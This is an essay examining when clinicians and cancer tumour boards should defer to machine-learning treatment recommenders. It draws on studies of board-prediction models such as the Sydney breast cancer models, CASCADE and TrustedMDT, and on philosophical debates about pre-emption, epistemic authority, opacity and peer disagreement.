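# Deference between clinicians and machine-learning recommenders in treatment decisions

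## Tumour boards, treatment recommenders and what deference means

Many cancer hospitals hold regular tumour boards, known in Britain as multidisciplinary team meetings, at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and other specialists recommend treatment for individual patients. Researchers and companies have also built recommenders, computer systems that propose or rank treatments for a particular patient. The board and the recommender sometimes disagree, and the treating clinician then has to judge how much weight to give the recommender's proposal and whether it is a reason to change the plan.

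For example, a surgeon has removed an 18-millimetre breast cancer from a 66-year-old woman. The tumour had oestrogen receptors, did not overproduce the growth-factor receptor HER2, and had spread to one lymph node in the armpit. The tumour board recommends hormone-blocking tablets (endocrine therapy) without chemotherapy. A recommender using the same pathology report recommends chemotherapy followed by the tablets. Both plans aim to lower the chance that the cancer returns, but chemotherapy would cause months of side effects.

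The woman is invented, but disagreements like this are common. *Computational prediction of multidisciplinary team decision-making for adjuvant breast cancer drug therapies* (Lin, Pokorny and colleagues, 2016) compared a Sydney board's verdicts with two published guidelines. On chemotherapy, the board matched the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) guideline in 57% of cases and the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) guideline in 47%. The guidelines matched each other in only 30%, partly because they set different thresholds for patients with one to three affected nodes. Some of the disagreement comes from intermediate verdicts such as "consider chemotherapy". If every verdict must be yes or no, the board's agreement with either guideline rises to between 63% and 75%.

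### How a board reaches its recommendation

Procedures differ between hospitals, but the order of business is similar. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* describes the process at a hospital in Van, Turkey, where the patient's own doctor sends the case to all members a week before the meeting. At the meeting, they review the patient's symptoms, examination findings, other illnesses, general fitness, blood results and pathology report. Radiologists and nuclear medicine specialists project the scans and read them again in front of everyone. Those present then discuss the case until they agree on a plan.

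British tumour boards discuss patients quickly. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026) surveyed 1,455 people who attend such meetings. In most specialties, the typical board had 11 to 20 people present and discussed 21 to 40 patients in one to two hours. Breast boards discussed 61 to 80 patients in two to three hours, or between one and a half and three minutes each. Those figures are members' own estimates, but researchers also found short discussions when they observed 624 of them for Cancer Research UK's *Improving the effectiveness of multidisciplinary team meetings in cancer services*. *Multidisciplinary team meetings in cancer care need to change* (Purushotham, 2017) reports that these discussions averaged two minutes per patient, with three members taking part.

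Much of the work is done before the meeting, which makes two minutes less alarming. Members in most specialties reported one to two hours of preparation per meeting. Still, the recommendation for a routine patient may be only three people's opinion of a summary that may itself be incomplete. In the Royal College of Radiologists survey, 44% of respondents complained of referral forms with too little information and 40% of missing pathology results. Some also pointed out that nobody at the meeting speaks for the patient.

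A tumour board gives a verdict on each possible treatment. The Sydney board used three verdicts: recommended, not recommended, and "for discussion", which left the decision to the clinic because it depended partly on how the patient reacted to hearing the risks and benefits. Of 975 chemotherapy verdicts, 35% were "recommended", 40% were "not recommended", and 25% were "for discussion".

Even a tumour board's firm verdict is usually advice. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Proposals for the reshaping of cancer services in England* (2025), boards "can only recommend a course of action", because the decision itself has to be made with the patient present and take account of her priorities. The treating clinician therefore discusses the recommendation with the patient without the board, and the plan may change as a result.

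### Where a recommender's advice comes from

The value of a recommender's proposal depends first on the sources its makers used to build the system. There are four main types, and some systems use more than one.

The oldest is expertise that specialists have written down, either as rules or as worked example cases. A computer version of the NCCN guideline would be a simple example. IBM's Watson for Oncology also belongs here, because it relied heavily on cases and advice from specialists at one New York cancer centre. In *An overview and a roadmap for artificial intelligence in hematology and oncology*, a consensus statement by a German expert group, Rösler, Altenbuchinger and colleagues (2023) observe that hand-written rules work for very simple tasks on tidy data but fail on free text and images. When such a system disagrees with a board, the board is in effect disagreeing with other specialists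 who have not seen the patient.

Other models learn from patient outcomes such as relapse, response to treatment and death. *CASCADE* (Daye, Parker and colleagues, 2024) mentions models that predict recurrence in breast cancer and response to immunotherapy in lung cancer. To turn such predictions into a recommendation, the system has to estimate how the same patient would fare under each available treatment and compare the results, but the records hold only the outcome of the treatment the patient received.

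Large language models learn from general text and produce an answer about a patient word by word, sometimes after looking up guidelines or trial reports. It is hard to say what kind of evidence such an answer is, because guidelines, trial reports and much weaker material may all have gone into the training text, and a clinician cannot readily tell which of them shaped the advice. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* covers a study in Hyderabad that presented 106 patients, with cancers at 21 different sites, to a tumour board and ChatGPT in parallel.

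Some systems are designed not to recommend a treatment. The prompt for the language model in *VISTA Architect* (2026), an assistant for tumour boards, tells it to set out options with their pros and cons "without choosing". If the model complies, the board has no recommendation to defer to, though members may still rely on the model's account of the patient's history.

The remaining source is the record of what boards have decided.

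### Models that predict the board

Models of this type use supervised learning. Rösler and colleagues explain that developers supply pairs of inputs and outputs, and the model learns to map each input to its output. Here the input is the patient's record and the output is the board's recommendation, which the training treats as correct.

Lin and colleagues used 1,065 early breast cancer cases that the Sydney board had discussed between January 2007 and March 2015. The data for each case included the patient's age, tumour size and grade, lymph node status and receptor results. They tried ten types of model, repeatedly training on nine tenths of the cases and testing on the rest. They mainly measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random patient for whom the board recommended the treatment higher than a random patient for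 whom it did not. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The best models reached 0.940 for chemotherapy, 0.899 for endocrine therapy and 0.977 for trastuzumab, a drug against HER2-positive tumours.

The models also predicted the board's chemotherapy decisions much better than the guidelines did. With "for discussion" counted as a yes, the best model identified 93% of the board's yeses and 89% of its noes. The NCCN rules identified 97% of the yeses but only 12% of the noes, because they recommend at least considering chemotherapy for nearly everyone.

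Lin and colleagues inferred that the board was weighing things that guidelines leave out, such as patients' preferences and local resources. That may be right, but their own result is partly evidence against it. The model's inputs did not include preferences or budgets, yet it predicted the chemotherapy recommendations very well, so much of the board's departure from the guidelines must have followed a regular pattern. Age seems to be part of that pattern. In a separate analysis, with other factors held equal, each extra year of age multiplied the odds of a chemotherapy recommendation by 0.86, which cuts the odds by almost four fifths over ten years. Older patients may want chemotherapy less often, and these data cannot separate that from a habit of the board.

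CASCADE applied the same idea to liver cancer, with weaker results. Daye and colleagues studied 140 patients whom a board at Massachusetts General Hospital had discussed in weekly one-hour sessions between August 2017 and August 2019. The board could recommend one or more of eight options. The researchers fed 24 clinical and imaging variables into a separate model for each option, each combining many small decision trees. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy of answering "no" for every patient.

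| Treatment | Share of patients for whom the board recommended it | AUC | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy or beads into the liver artery | 30% | 0.61 | 64% | 70% |
| Radioactive beads into the liver artery | 19% | 0.61 | 78% | 81% |
| Ablation (destroying the tumour with heat) | 38% | 0.80 | 69% | 62% |
| External radiotherapy | 26% | 0.55 | 57% | 74% |
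| Surgical removal | 16% | 0.81 | 90% | 84% |
| Transplant | 13% | 0.88 | 85% | 87% |
| Chemotherapy | 11% | 0.72 | 85% | 89% |
| Palliative care | 7% | 0.85 | 92% | 93% |

For six of the eight treatments, always answering "no" would have matched the board more often than the model did. Some of those gaps mean little, because the test set was a fifth of 140 patients, or about 28, and a difference of one or two percentage points is less than one patient. The AUC for transplant shows that the model still ranked those patients fairly well, but the radiotherapy model was close to guessing. Daye and colleagues claim in their abstract that the predictions beat those from published guidelines, but they report no such comparison in their results.

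Even if CASCADE had scored perfectly, that would not show whether the board chose well. Training teaches the model to estimate the probability of each board verdict from the facts on a patient's record. It does not take into account which treatment would in fact serve her best. Whenever the model disagrees with the board, the scoring counts an error against the model, even if the model's choice would have been better for the patient. If the Sydney board gave older women too little chemotherapy, a model that copied it faithfully would do the same and score higher for doing so.

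Such a model can still flag cases where a board departs from its own habits. Occasional lapses, such as a misread receptor result or a rushed case at the end of a long list, tend to have little effect on a model trained on hundreds of cases, so it mostly learns the board's habits. If the recommender in the opening example were of this type, its proposal would mean roughly that the board had usually recommended chemotherapy for women with similar tumours. That would be a good reason to review her case. Someone may have made a mistake, or the members may have known something about her that the model's inputs leave out. Showing that the habit itself is mistaken requires other evidence, such as trials or patients' outcomes.

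### TrustedMDT, a system for use in the meeting

More recent systems aim to assist during the meeting itself. TrustedMDT, which the oncologist Andrew Soltan leads at Oxford, runs inside Microsoft Teams, which the local boards already use. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025) describes three agents, meaning programs that carry out a task in several steps with access to data and tools. A summarisation agent condenses the electronic record, including scan reports, pathology and biomarker tests, into an account of the tumour. A staging agent uses international standards to work out how far the disease has advanced. A treatment planning agent drafts recommendations. Clinicians can add information during the discussion and question the system's rationale.

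The planning agent relies on the NCCN and ESMO guidelines, according to *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University*. Both sets of guidelines have changed since Lin and colleagues compared them. But wherever they still differ, the agent needs a way to choose between them, which the project page does not describe.

*The TrustedMDT multi-agent ai copilot for tumour boards* (Soltan, Patel and Sharma, 2025) sets out a protocol for a two-phase pilot. In the first phase, the team runs the system on anonymous cases and compares its output with experts' decisions and physicians' preferences. In the second, Oxford clinicians use it in simulated meetings. Like CASCADE's scoring, the comparison with experts' decisions counts a departure from the experts against the system even where they were wrong. Asking physicians which plan they prefer helps somewhat, because they can choose the system's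 plan, but the standard is still expert opinion.

No results from either phase could be found as of early October 2026. The University of Oxford itself cautioned that the tool needs further evaluation before it can be considered safe for clinical use. *Towards sustainable multidisciplinary renal cancer tumour boards* nevertheless counts TrustedMDT among tools that can improve patient outcomes, which the pilot cannot show because its meetings are simulated. The lack of clinical evidence is common in this area. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* classes the Microsoft software that connects TrustedMDT's agents as an integration prototype, and *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) finds that researchers have tested treatment-planning agents mostly in simulations or on past cases.

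### Authority and deference

In Soltan's description of TrustedMDT, a human remains "the final decision-maker". That person therefore has decision authority, the recognised right to make the final choice regardless of who knows more. The law on that right, and on who is responsible for its use, differs between countries. Soltan's description leaves open who has epistemic authority. A source has epistemic authority for someone when it is so much better placed than that person to answer a question that its verdict gives them a special reason to believe it.

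Epistemic authority is relative to a person and a question. On whether a tumour is removable, a liver surgeon may have it for a family doctor but not for another liver surgeon. It is also often separate from the authority to decide. A woman with breast cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, though she knows far less oncology than the tumour board does. A recommender might predict her risk of relapse better than any of them and still have no right to decide. Keeping a human in charge therefore does not settle what that person should believe.

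Deference is adopting another source's verdict because that source gave it. A clinician who had already reached the same conclusion is not deferring, and neither is one who changes her mind after checking a reason for herself. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* contains an example of the second. A board discussed 17 patients and made its decisions before seeing the output of two language models. For one patient, the output pointed to a follow-up examination that nobody had yet done, and the board improved its recommendation. The members could confirm from the patient's file that the examination was missing, so they did not need to trust the model. If the model had simply ranked radiotherapy above surgery, without giving a reason they could check, changing the plan would have been deference.

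A clinician can defer in belief, in action, or in both. The woman's oncologist might believe, purely on the basis of the recommender's output, that chemotherapy would lower her risk, but prescribe the tablets alone because she does not want chemotherapy. That is deference in belief only. A junior doctor might arrange the treatment that the board recommended despite thinking it a mistake, which is deference in action only. Belief also comes in degrees, while treatment often does not. The recommender's proposal might raise the oncologist's confidence in chemotherapy from 30% to 45% without changing the prescription.

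How much deference makes sense also depends on whether the question is one of diagnosis or treatment. TrustedMDT's staging agent does something close to diagnosis. A written standard defines the right answer, and an operation or a second pathologist can often confirm it. A machine's accuracy on such questions can be measured over many cases, and Rösler and colleagues note that most approved AI algorithms in medicine work on images. The planning agent's recommendations are harder to check, because if the woman takes the tablets alone and stays well, nobody learns how she would have done with chemotherapy.

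Treatment choices also involve risks and values. Suppose chemotherapy would cut her chance of relapse within ten years from 15% to 12% (the figures are invented). The board and the recommender might give the same numbers but favour different treatments because one in effect gives less weight to side effects. Medical expertise helps in estimating the risks, but whether a reduction of three percentage points is worth months of chemotherapy depends on what she cares about, and neither the board nor the recommender is obviously a better judge of that than she is. Many of the Sydney board's 240 "for discussion" verdicts probably involved choices of this kind.

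## Should the less reliable judge defer to the more reliable one?

If the recommender that proposed chemotherapy for the 66-year-old woman had a better record than her tumour board on cases like hers, her oncologist would have good reason to believe it. Some philosophers argue that the oncologist should also stop weighing her own reasons, because the verdict of a more reliable source replaces them. They call this pre-emption. Defenders of the rival total evidence view agree that such a verdict is strong evidence, but they think the oncologist should weigh it together with everything else she knows about the patient.

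### The track-record argument

Pre-emption began as an idea about political authority. Joseph Raz argued that people sometimes do better at what they ought to do if they follow an authority's commands than if they act on their own reasons. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. Popowicz (2021), in *Doctor Knows Best*, quotes her as holding that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" on the matter "and is not simply added to them". For a clinician and a recommender, the argument runs like this:

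1. On questions of this kind, the recommender is right more often than the clinician.
2. The clinician cannot tell which of its verdicts are the wrong ones.
3. If she gives her own reasons any weight, she will sometimes end up with a different verdict, or at least a different degree of confidence.
4. Given 1 and 2, those differences will usually take her further from the truth.
5. So she should adopt the recommender's verdict and give her own reasons no weight.

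In an invented example, a recommender and a clinician each judge whether each of 100 patients should have chemotherapy. The recommender is right about 80 patients and the clinician about 70, and they disagree about 30. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. The recommender must be right in 20 disagreements and the clinician in 10 to account for the gap of ten in their totals. If the clinician always follows the recommender, she gets 80 right. If she follows her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements, she can expect to get 75 right.

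The word "random" matters because a clinician who could recognise some of the recommender's mistakes would do better than 80. Popowicz gives one reason why a defender of pre-emption might accept that she cannot recognise them. An authority has presumably already considered all the relevant evidence, so someone who adds her own reasons to its verdict counts the same evidence twice.

Arnon Keren also defends pre-emption, but bases it on trust rather than track record. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) explains his position as follows: to trust a person is to accept that her word gives a pre-emptive reason for belief, and only someone who responds to reasons can give one. On this view, a tumour board could pre-empt a clinician's reasoning, but an opaque recommender could not, however good its record. The track-record argument has no such restriction, so it matters most for recommenders.

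### Applying the argument to clinicians

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, consider a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan. They argue that he should adopt an MRI specialist's reading, partly because she knows more and makes fewer mistakes. By the same reasoning, if an AI system outperforms the specialist in every respect in which she outperforms him, she should align her verdict with its output. They call this an epistemic obligation and add that other considerations can override it.

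They are writing about future systems, which they assume will outperform clinicians. The supporting results they cite come mostly from diagnosis. In one study, a classifier distinguished radiation damage from a returning brain tumour in 12 of 15 cases, compared with 7 and 8 for two expert neuroradiologists. In another, a network that made referral recommendations from retinal scans had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists. The gap between the network and the clinicians narrowed considerably when the clinicians also had the patient's history and notes, as they normally would.

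Bjerring and Busch set that last finding aside because they assume that AI systems will eventually have more information than any human expert. That is a big assumption for treatment decisions, which depend partly on what the patient says in the clinic. A clinician has the obligation they describe only once a system is better at the decision she is making, and fifteen brain scans are no evidence that a system is better at decisions about chemotherapy.

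In a footnote, they also raise the possibility, without endorsing it, that a practitioner might be excused for not following a superior system if medical judgement includes a practical skill that nobody can encode in a computer. It is hard to see how this could be a general excuse. If a clinician's know-how improves her decisions, the improvement should show in her record. If the system's record is still better, it outperforms her even with that know-how. To justify a departure, she would need some sign that her skill is making the difference for this patient.

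Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens are more hesitant. In their example, again a diagnostic one, a dermatologist and a classifier reach different diagnoses of a skin disease with similar confidence. The classifier does not show how it reached its answer, so the dermatologist has little to examine. Funer quotes them asking whether she should get her superior out of bed for another opinion, or whether the superior would be "rightfully mad" because the algorithm had already given a clear diagnosis. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) say Grote and Berens think deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice" because the algorithm probably learned from several experts. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma themselves doubt that authority has to settle such disagreements. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) cites Grote and Berens's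 paper for an obligation to defer, a stronger claim than the quoted wording supports.

Their reason for deferring is that several experts are usually better than one. This is persuasive for a dermatologist working alone at night, but much less so for a tumour board, which already consists of several experts. It is weaker still if the recommender learned from the same board's past decisions, as the Sydney models did. Following the recommender would then mean preferring the board's habits to its judgement of this patient. "Similar confidence" also doesn't show that the two parties are equally reliable, because a classifier or a dermatologist may report 80% confidence in cases where they are right 60% of the time.

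### Objections to pre-emption

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that three standard objections to pre-emption are all more serious when the authority is an AI system.

An authority can overlook reasons that a less expert person has. Suppose the woman has heart failure, nobody entered it on the form that the recommender used, and the proposed drugs can damage the heart. An oncologist who gave her own reasons no weight would still prescribe the drugs. Lange thinks that a system's good statistical record makes this error more likely, because users assume that its recommendations already reflect their reasons. It is easier to find out what a human specialist did not know.

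A defender of pre-emption can plausibly answer that the missing diagnosis is a reason to doubt that the recommender's verdict applies to this patient, and that pre-emption tells the oncologist to drop her own reasons about chemotherapy only when the verdict does apply. But to notice the omission, she has to keep reading the file and know what the recommender was given. In practice, she also has to keep thinking about chemotherapy. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority, and the two are hard to separate in the clinic. If a recommender proposed six months of chemotherapy for a man with two weeks to live, the absurdity of the plan would be the best evidence that the system had gone wrong, and a clinician who had stopped considering whether its plans made sense would miss it.

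Jennifer Lackey also objects that pre-emption can trap people in a bad community, because those who trust a misguided authority must discard the reasons that might have alerted them. Lange adds that AI systems do not hesitate or express doubt, so their users get fewer warnings. (This is less true of language models, which can visibly contradict themselves.) In a hospital, clinicians might become trapped this way if a recommender learns from the board's decisions. They would follow its recommendations, and their decisions would then become training data for the next version. Agreement between the board and the recommender would rise every year, whether or not patients did better.

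In routine use, it seems a hospital can guard against this by having outsiders audit the recommender against patients' outcomes, without needing every clinician to second-guess every recommendation, provided that the auditors form their own judgement and somebody keeps the skills to do so.

Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy object that pre-emption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. As Popowicz explains the worry, someone could have many reasons to think a claim false and still have to believe it on an authority's word. Human experts can often address this by explaining their reasoning, and Jäger thinks the authorities worth having are those who can guide others to understanding. An opaque system gives only an output, with no explanation. In Lange's example, a doctor who defers to a system's diagnosis without knowing which features counted most gives up her own grounds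 without gaining new ones.

For a single decision, deferring may be justified. If the woman is more likely to survive on the recommender's plan, her oncologist's loss of understanding matters little by comparison, and the oncologist can still remember why she would have chosen differently. The loss becomes more serious with repetition. Lange worries that specialists who consistently defer will lose the ability to check the system, which they will need when they treat a kind of patient for whom it works badly.

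### Lange's total evidence view

Lange proposes that a user should treat the system's output as a contributory reason, which she adds to her own reasons instead of replacing them. He turns this into a rule. The user defers to a recognised artificial authority by default, and withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
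- There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The heart failure that nobody entered on the form falls under the last of these. If the recommender's makers had tested it only on women under 60, the question about a 66-year-old would be outside its proven area. In either case, the oncologist can enter the missing fact and ask for a new assessment, if the system allows it, or weigh the output against her own reasoning. Lange does not say how much weight she should give the output.

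The condition about disagreement with a comparable authority is the most awkward one for tumour boards. If the board is about as reliable as the recommender, their disagreement suspends deference and leaves the oncologist without guidance when she needs it. If the recommender is clearly more reliable, the condition does not apply and she defers to it. To apply the rule, she needs to know how reliable the board is compared with the recommender, and for most treatment decisions nobody has told her.

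It is also doubtful that this rule is a total evidence view. Suppose none of the four conditions holds, and the oncologist is very confident that a tumour of this size and grade does not call for chemotherapy, but the recommender had the size and grade and recommended it. If she weighed all the evidence, her confidence would count for something and might occasionally prevail. Under Lange's rule she defers, just as she would under pre-emption. A sensible defender of pre-emption would also accept most of the exceptions, since a breast cancer recommender is not an authority on lymphoma.

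So the two views differ less in practice than their definitions suggest, and the outcome depends on how broadly a clinician reads the exceptions. In the invented example, the clinician and the recommender disagreed about 30 patients, and she was right about 10 of them. If she finds grounds to depart in 12 of the 30 and is right about 8 of those, her total of correct decisions rises from 80 to 84. If she finds grounds in 24 cases, it falls to 76, even though those 24 include all 10 patients she was right about. With two treatment options, departing improves her total only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it.

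The exception for unconsidered reasons is the easiest to apply too broadly, because a system has almost always plausibly left out something about the patient. When the system is opaque, the clinician can judge only whether an omission is plausible. A published list of inputs would help. The Sydney models, for example, had no input for a patient's preferences, so their recommendations would not have accounted for a strong aversion to chemotherapy. But a factor missing from the list may still be partly captured by other inputs. If age partly stands in for frailty, a clinician who adjusts for frailty herself may be counting it twice.

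One clear advantage of the rule over strict pre-emption is that a clinician must stay involved in the case to watch for the four conditions. Lange argues that this protects her skills and gives human oversight a purpose beyond accountability. He also thinks that few current systems would qualify as authorities. Narrow imaging tools that have passed rigorous clinical validation come closest. The default of deferring would therefore not yet apply to most treatment recommenders.

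### Whether a system without reasons can be an authority

The argument so far has assumed that a good track record is enough to make something an authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They also deny that a system's high accuracy obliges people to rely on its predictions. However, they hold that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own practice, the two form a hybrid agent, which can be both an expert and an authority. Even on its own, AI can hold "weak authority in certain contexts", according to IBME's *New Publication*, an announcement by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich.

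The best reply is that the track-record argument doesn't require the recommender to understand anything. A thermometer understands nothing about fever, but a doctor who trusts her hand over a working thermometer is making a mistake. Replying to a different critic in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) point out that the comparison between AI and experts was meant to show that AI could be a source of epistemic authority, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that a single thing can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

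Understanding may still matter as a sign that a judge's good record will extend to new kinds of cases. Funer cites Alvin Goldman's view that expertise includes the capacity to answer new questions as well as a stock of correct information. An oncologist who understands why a drug works can use that knowledge when a patient has an unusual combination of illnesses. If a recommender has no such understanding, its results on ordinary patients are weaker evidence of how it will do with unusual ones, which is a reason to test it on unusual patients before deferring to it.

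Treating the oncologist and the recommender as a single hybrid agent with joint authority does not settle disagreements between them. If only one of them recommends chemotherapy, somebody still has to decide whose recommendation to follow.

Rico Hauswald argues that artificial authorities are possible. According to Lange, he defines authority by its function, so anything in a better position to provide reliable knowledge counts as an authority, whether or not it has beliefs. Lange agrees, and answers the usual objection that authorities must have beliefs by arguing that if some AI systems already serve as authorities, that is a reason to give up any definition that requires beliefs. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, groups Hauswald with others who revise existing concepts to fit AI, and expresses doubt that this approach helps much with the important questions.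 The criticism has some merit, because calling a recommender an authority does not make it any more reliable, and a clinician still has to find out whether she should believe it.

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues against Hauswald that language models cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. But a table of drug interactions cannot take responsibility either, and it may still give a doctor a very strong reason to believe that two drugs are dangerous together. Accountability is more useful when nobody has measured reliability. A surgeon who must answer for a bad recommendation has a motive to be careful, and patients reasonably count that in her favour. Mizrahi's objection is therefore stronger against a language model that nobody has tested on treatment decisions than against a recommender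 with a long, well-audited record.

#### Opaque but reliable

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offer a more modest defence. They hold that trust in medical AI depends on whether its outputs are reliable and does not necessarily require transparency. Funer groups them with the philosopher Alex John London, who thinks hospitals should care more about validating a system's accuracy than about explaining its workings. On this view, an oncologist could be justified in relying on a recommender that nobody can explain, if there was good evidence that it works.

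Hatherley would object to the word "trust". In his example, a burglar relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday but does not trust her to. Trust requires the trusted party to have goodwill or an obligation, and a recommender has neither. He worries that patients will have shallower relationships if machines displace their doctors' authority. This may be a real loss to patients, but it does not show that the machine's recommendation is wrong. Reliance is enough for deciding what to believe about the treatment.

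A bigger difficulty is that Durán and Jongsma's defence depends on evidence of reliability, which is scarce for treatment choices. Pozzi and colleagues observe that the notion of accuracy suits treatment recommendations less well than diagnoses. Without a track record, a clinician could still check the reasons behind a recommendation, but an opaque system doesn't provide them. Even when a system has a good track record, opacity makes its errors harder to spot, because a bare ranking of treatments includes no reasons to check against the patient's file. Whether clinicians catch more errors when a system explains itself is an empirical question.

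#### The physician's standing

Patients accept a doctor's advice because she is an expert, but Funer argues that their ability to question her reasons is what makes it legitimate for her to give it. During the 2021 vaccination campaign, patients who had heard about rare side effects wanted to know what the published risks meant for them personally. A physician could help by explaining where the figures came from and why she had reached her own view. Funer objects that if she adopts an opaque output that contradicts her judgement, she can no longer do this and loses her epistemic authority on that point. He also thinks that she cannot take responsibility for such a recommendation.

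Bjerring and Busch illustrate the problem with a patient called Mary, for whom a network ranks the removal of both breasts far above chemotherapy or hormone treatment. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option but cannot explain why the network gave the other two such low chances of success. If Mary would much prefer hormone treatment, she needs to know why the network rated its chances so low.

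The doctor can still give Mary reasons to follow the system's advice. If it were true, she could tell Mary that the system was tested on several thousand women with Mary's type of cancer, and that those who followed its advice lived longer than those who followed their doctors'. Mary could question these reasons by asking whether the women in the test were like her, how large the difference was and who ran the study. Doctors already rely in this way on blood tests whose chemistry they could not explain.

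Bjerring and Busch anticipate the comparison. They say that an expert somewhere can usually explain how a blood test works. Even when nobody knows a drug's mechanism, the doctor can describe who took part in the trials, how the trials worked and how large the effect was. They argue that such basic information may not be available for a black box, because the network may combine hundreds of variables in ways that make no sense to anyone. They imagine one that draws on a patient's hair colour, coffee consumption and holidays in Italy. But the information they list for the drug is all about its trials, and a hospital could have the same information about a recommender, however strange its inner workings. Their argument is effective against recommenders that nobody has tested in this way, which for now includes a good many.

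Despite his objection, Funer accepts opaque systems for decisions that are "medical in the narrow sense", where little needs justifying beyond the evidence. He asks for more insight into the system as the consequences for the patient's life become greater. An opaque system could reasonably estimate the woman's risk of relapse with and without chemotherapy, which is a narrowly medical question. But deciding whether the benefit is worth months of side effects is not narrowly medical, so a bare recommendation that combines the two questions is less useful to her than the two risk estimates.

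#### Whether medicine needs causes

A further objection is that AI does not use medicine's method of inquiry. Popowicz grounds a doctor's authority in her ability to take part in a practice of inquiry that her patient cannot join directly. Others have used this account to argue that medical AI cannot be an authority in medicine, because it finds statistical patterns whereas medical practice looks for causes. They conclude that AI should be subject to the authority of medical practice and serve as one more tool. Hatherley similarly notes that identifying causes is one of a clinician's basic tasks, and that networks which learn only from correlations have a limited capacity for it.

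London replies that medicine often does without causal explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for many years without knowing how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium is still poorly understood. Other treatments rested on causal theories that later proved false. He concludes that careful empirical findings are often a safer guide than theories about what explains them.

This is a good reply if "causes" means mechanisms. But treatment decisions require causal knowledge in another sense, because the oncologist needs to know whether chemotherapy would lower this woman's risk. A pattern in hospital records may not reveal that. If doctors mostly gave chemotherapy to younger and fitter women, those women might live longer even if the drugs did nothing. A network trained on such records could predict survival very accurately and still be wrong about the effect of chemotherapy. A randomised trial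 avoids this problem because it assigns the drug at random, and it can show that a treatment works without showing how.

The objection therefore holds against any recommender that infers the best treatment from ordinary records without dealing with this problem, but not against AI in general. A recommender that estimates benefit from randomised trials has the same causal evidence as the board. A specialist who relies on how her own past patients fared faces the same objection as the network.

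### Would the tumour board pass?

If these tests are fair for a recommender, they are fair for the board too. Its members' training and experience give it an obvious claim to authority over the patient or her family doctor. Its claim over her oncologist, who may sit on the board herself, has to rest on something else, such as the combination of specialties or members' chance to correct one another. A surgeon and a radiologist know things about this tumour that the oncologist does not. But few of them speak in British meetings, and how much their presence helps depends on whether they do.

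Most boards do no better than the recommender on the track-record test, because nobody knows how their patients would have done on the treatments the boards rejected. Evidence-based medicine also ranks expert opinion low in its hierarchies of evidence, which Popowicz counts as one of the difficulties for any claim that "doctor knows best".

Popowicz's own account requires an authority to have both the skills for a practice of inquiry and enough access to the relevant evidence. Boards usually have the skills, but their access is less certain, given that members of British boards complained of gaps in referral forms and pathology results.

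Lange's four conditions would also suspend deference to a board quite often. A board that mainly sees common breast cancers may be outside its proven area with a rare one. The Sydney board recommended chemotherapy less often for older patients, which might or might not be a systematic error. Published guidelines are arguably a comparable authority, and the board often departed from them on chemotherapy. The treating clinician can also expect to learn of reasons the board did not consider as soon as she talks to the patient.

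The board does much better at giving reasons. When Popowicz suggested to a dermatologist that a new foam mattress might have caused his rash, the dermatologist told him to forget about the mattress. He thinks medical authority typically works this way. The expert tells others which considerations matter and how to weigh them, and they can bring her evidence she has not seen. An oncologist who discovers the patient's heart failure after the meeting can call the cardiologist or raise the case again the following week, and the members can tell her whether it changes their advice. A recommender can respond only if it can take the new fact as input, and it may not be able to provide a reason why its answer did or did not change.

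Still, the reasons people give are not always the ones that led to their decisions. London compares an opaque network to a clinician's judgement, which others often cannot inspect. Funer rightly replies that one can at least question the clinician, but the clinician's answers may be incomplete. Members of the Sydney board may never have mentioned how strongly age affected their chemotherapy verdicts, and Lin and colleagues could see the pattern only by analysing hundreds of cases together. The same kind of analysis works on a recommender, whether or not it gives reasons for its recommendations.

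So neither clinicians nor recommenders usually have the track record that would justify pre-emption. A board could start to build one by recording each patient's expected chance of relapse under the plan it recommends, then comparing those estimates with the outcomes. A hospital could test the recommender the same way on the same patients. These comparisons would show whether the estimates can be trusted, but not whether another plan would have been better.

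## How far a disagreement should move each judgement

A clinician who rejects pre-emption still has to decide how much to revise her judgement when a recommender disagrees with it. Philosophers have mostly studied this question for epistemic peers, who are about equally well informed and reliable. A tumour board and a recommender are probably not peers, but one principle from the debate also applies to them. Under that principle, how much each should revise depends mainly on which of them was right in their past disagreements.

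### Equal weight and steadfastness

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who often split restaurant bills in their heads. They usually agree, and when they don't, each has been right equally often. Tonight one works out that each diner owes $43 and the other gets $45. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. Christensen thinks both friends should now consider the two answers about equally likely, a position known as the equal weight view.

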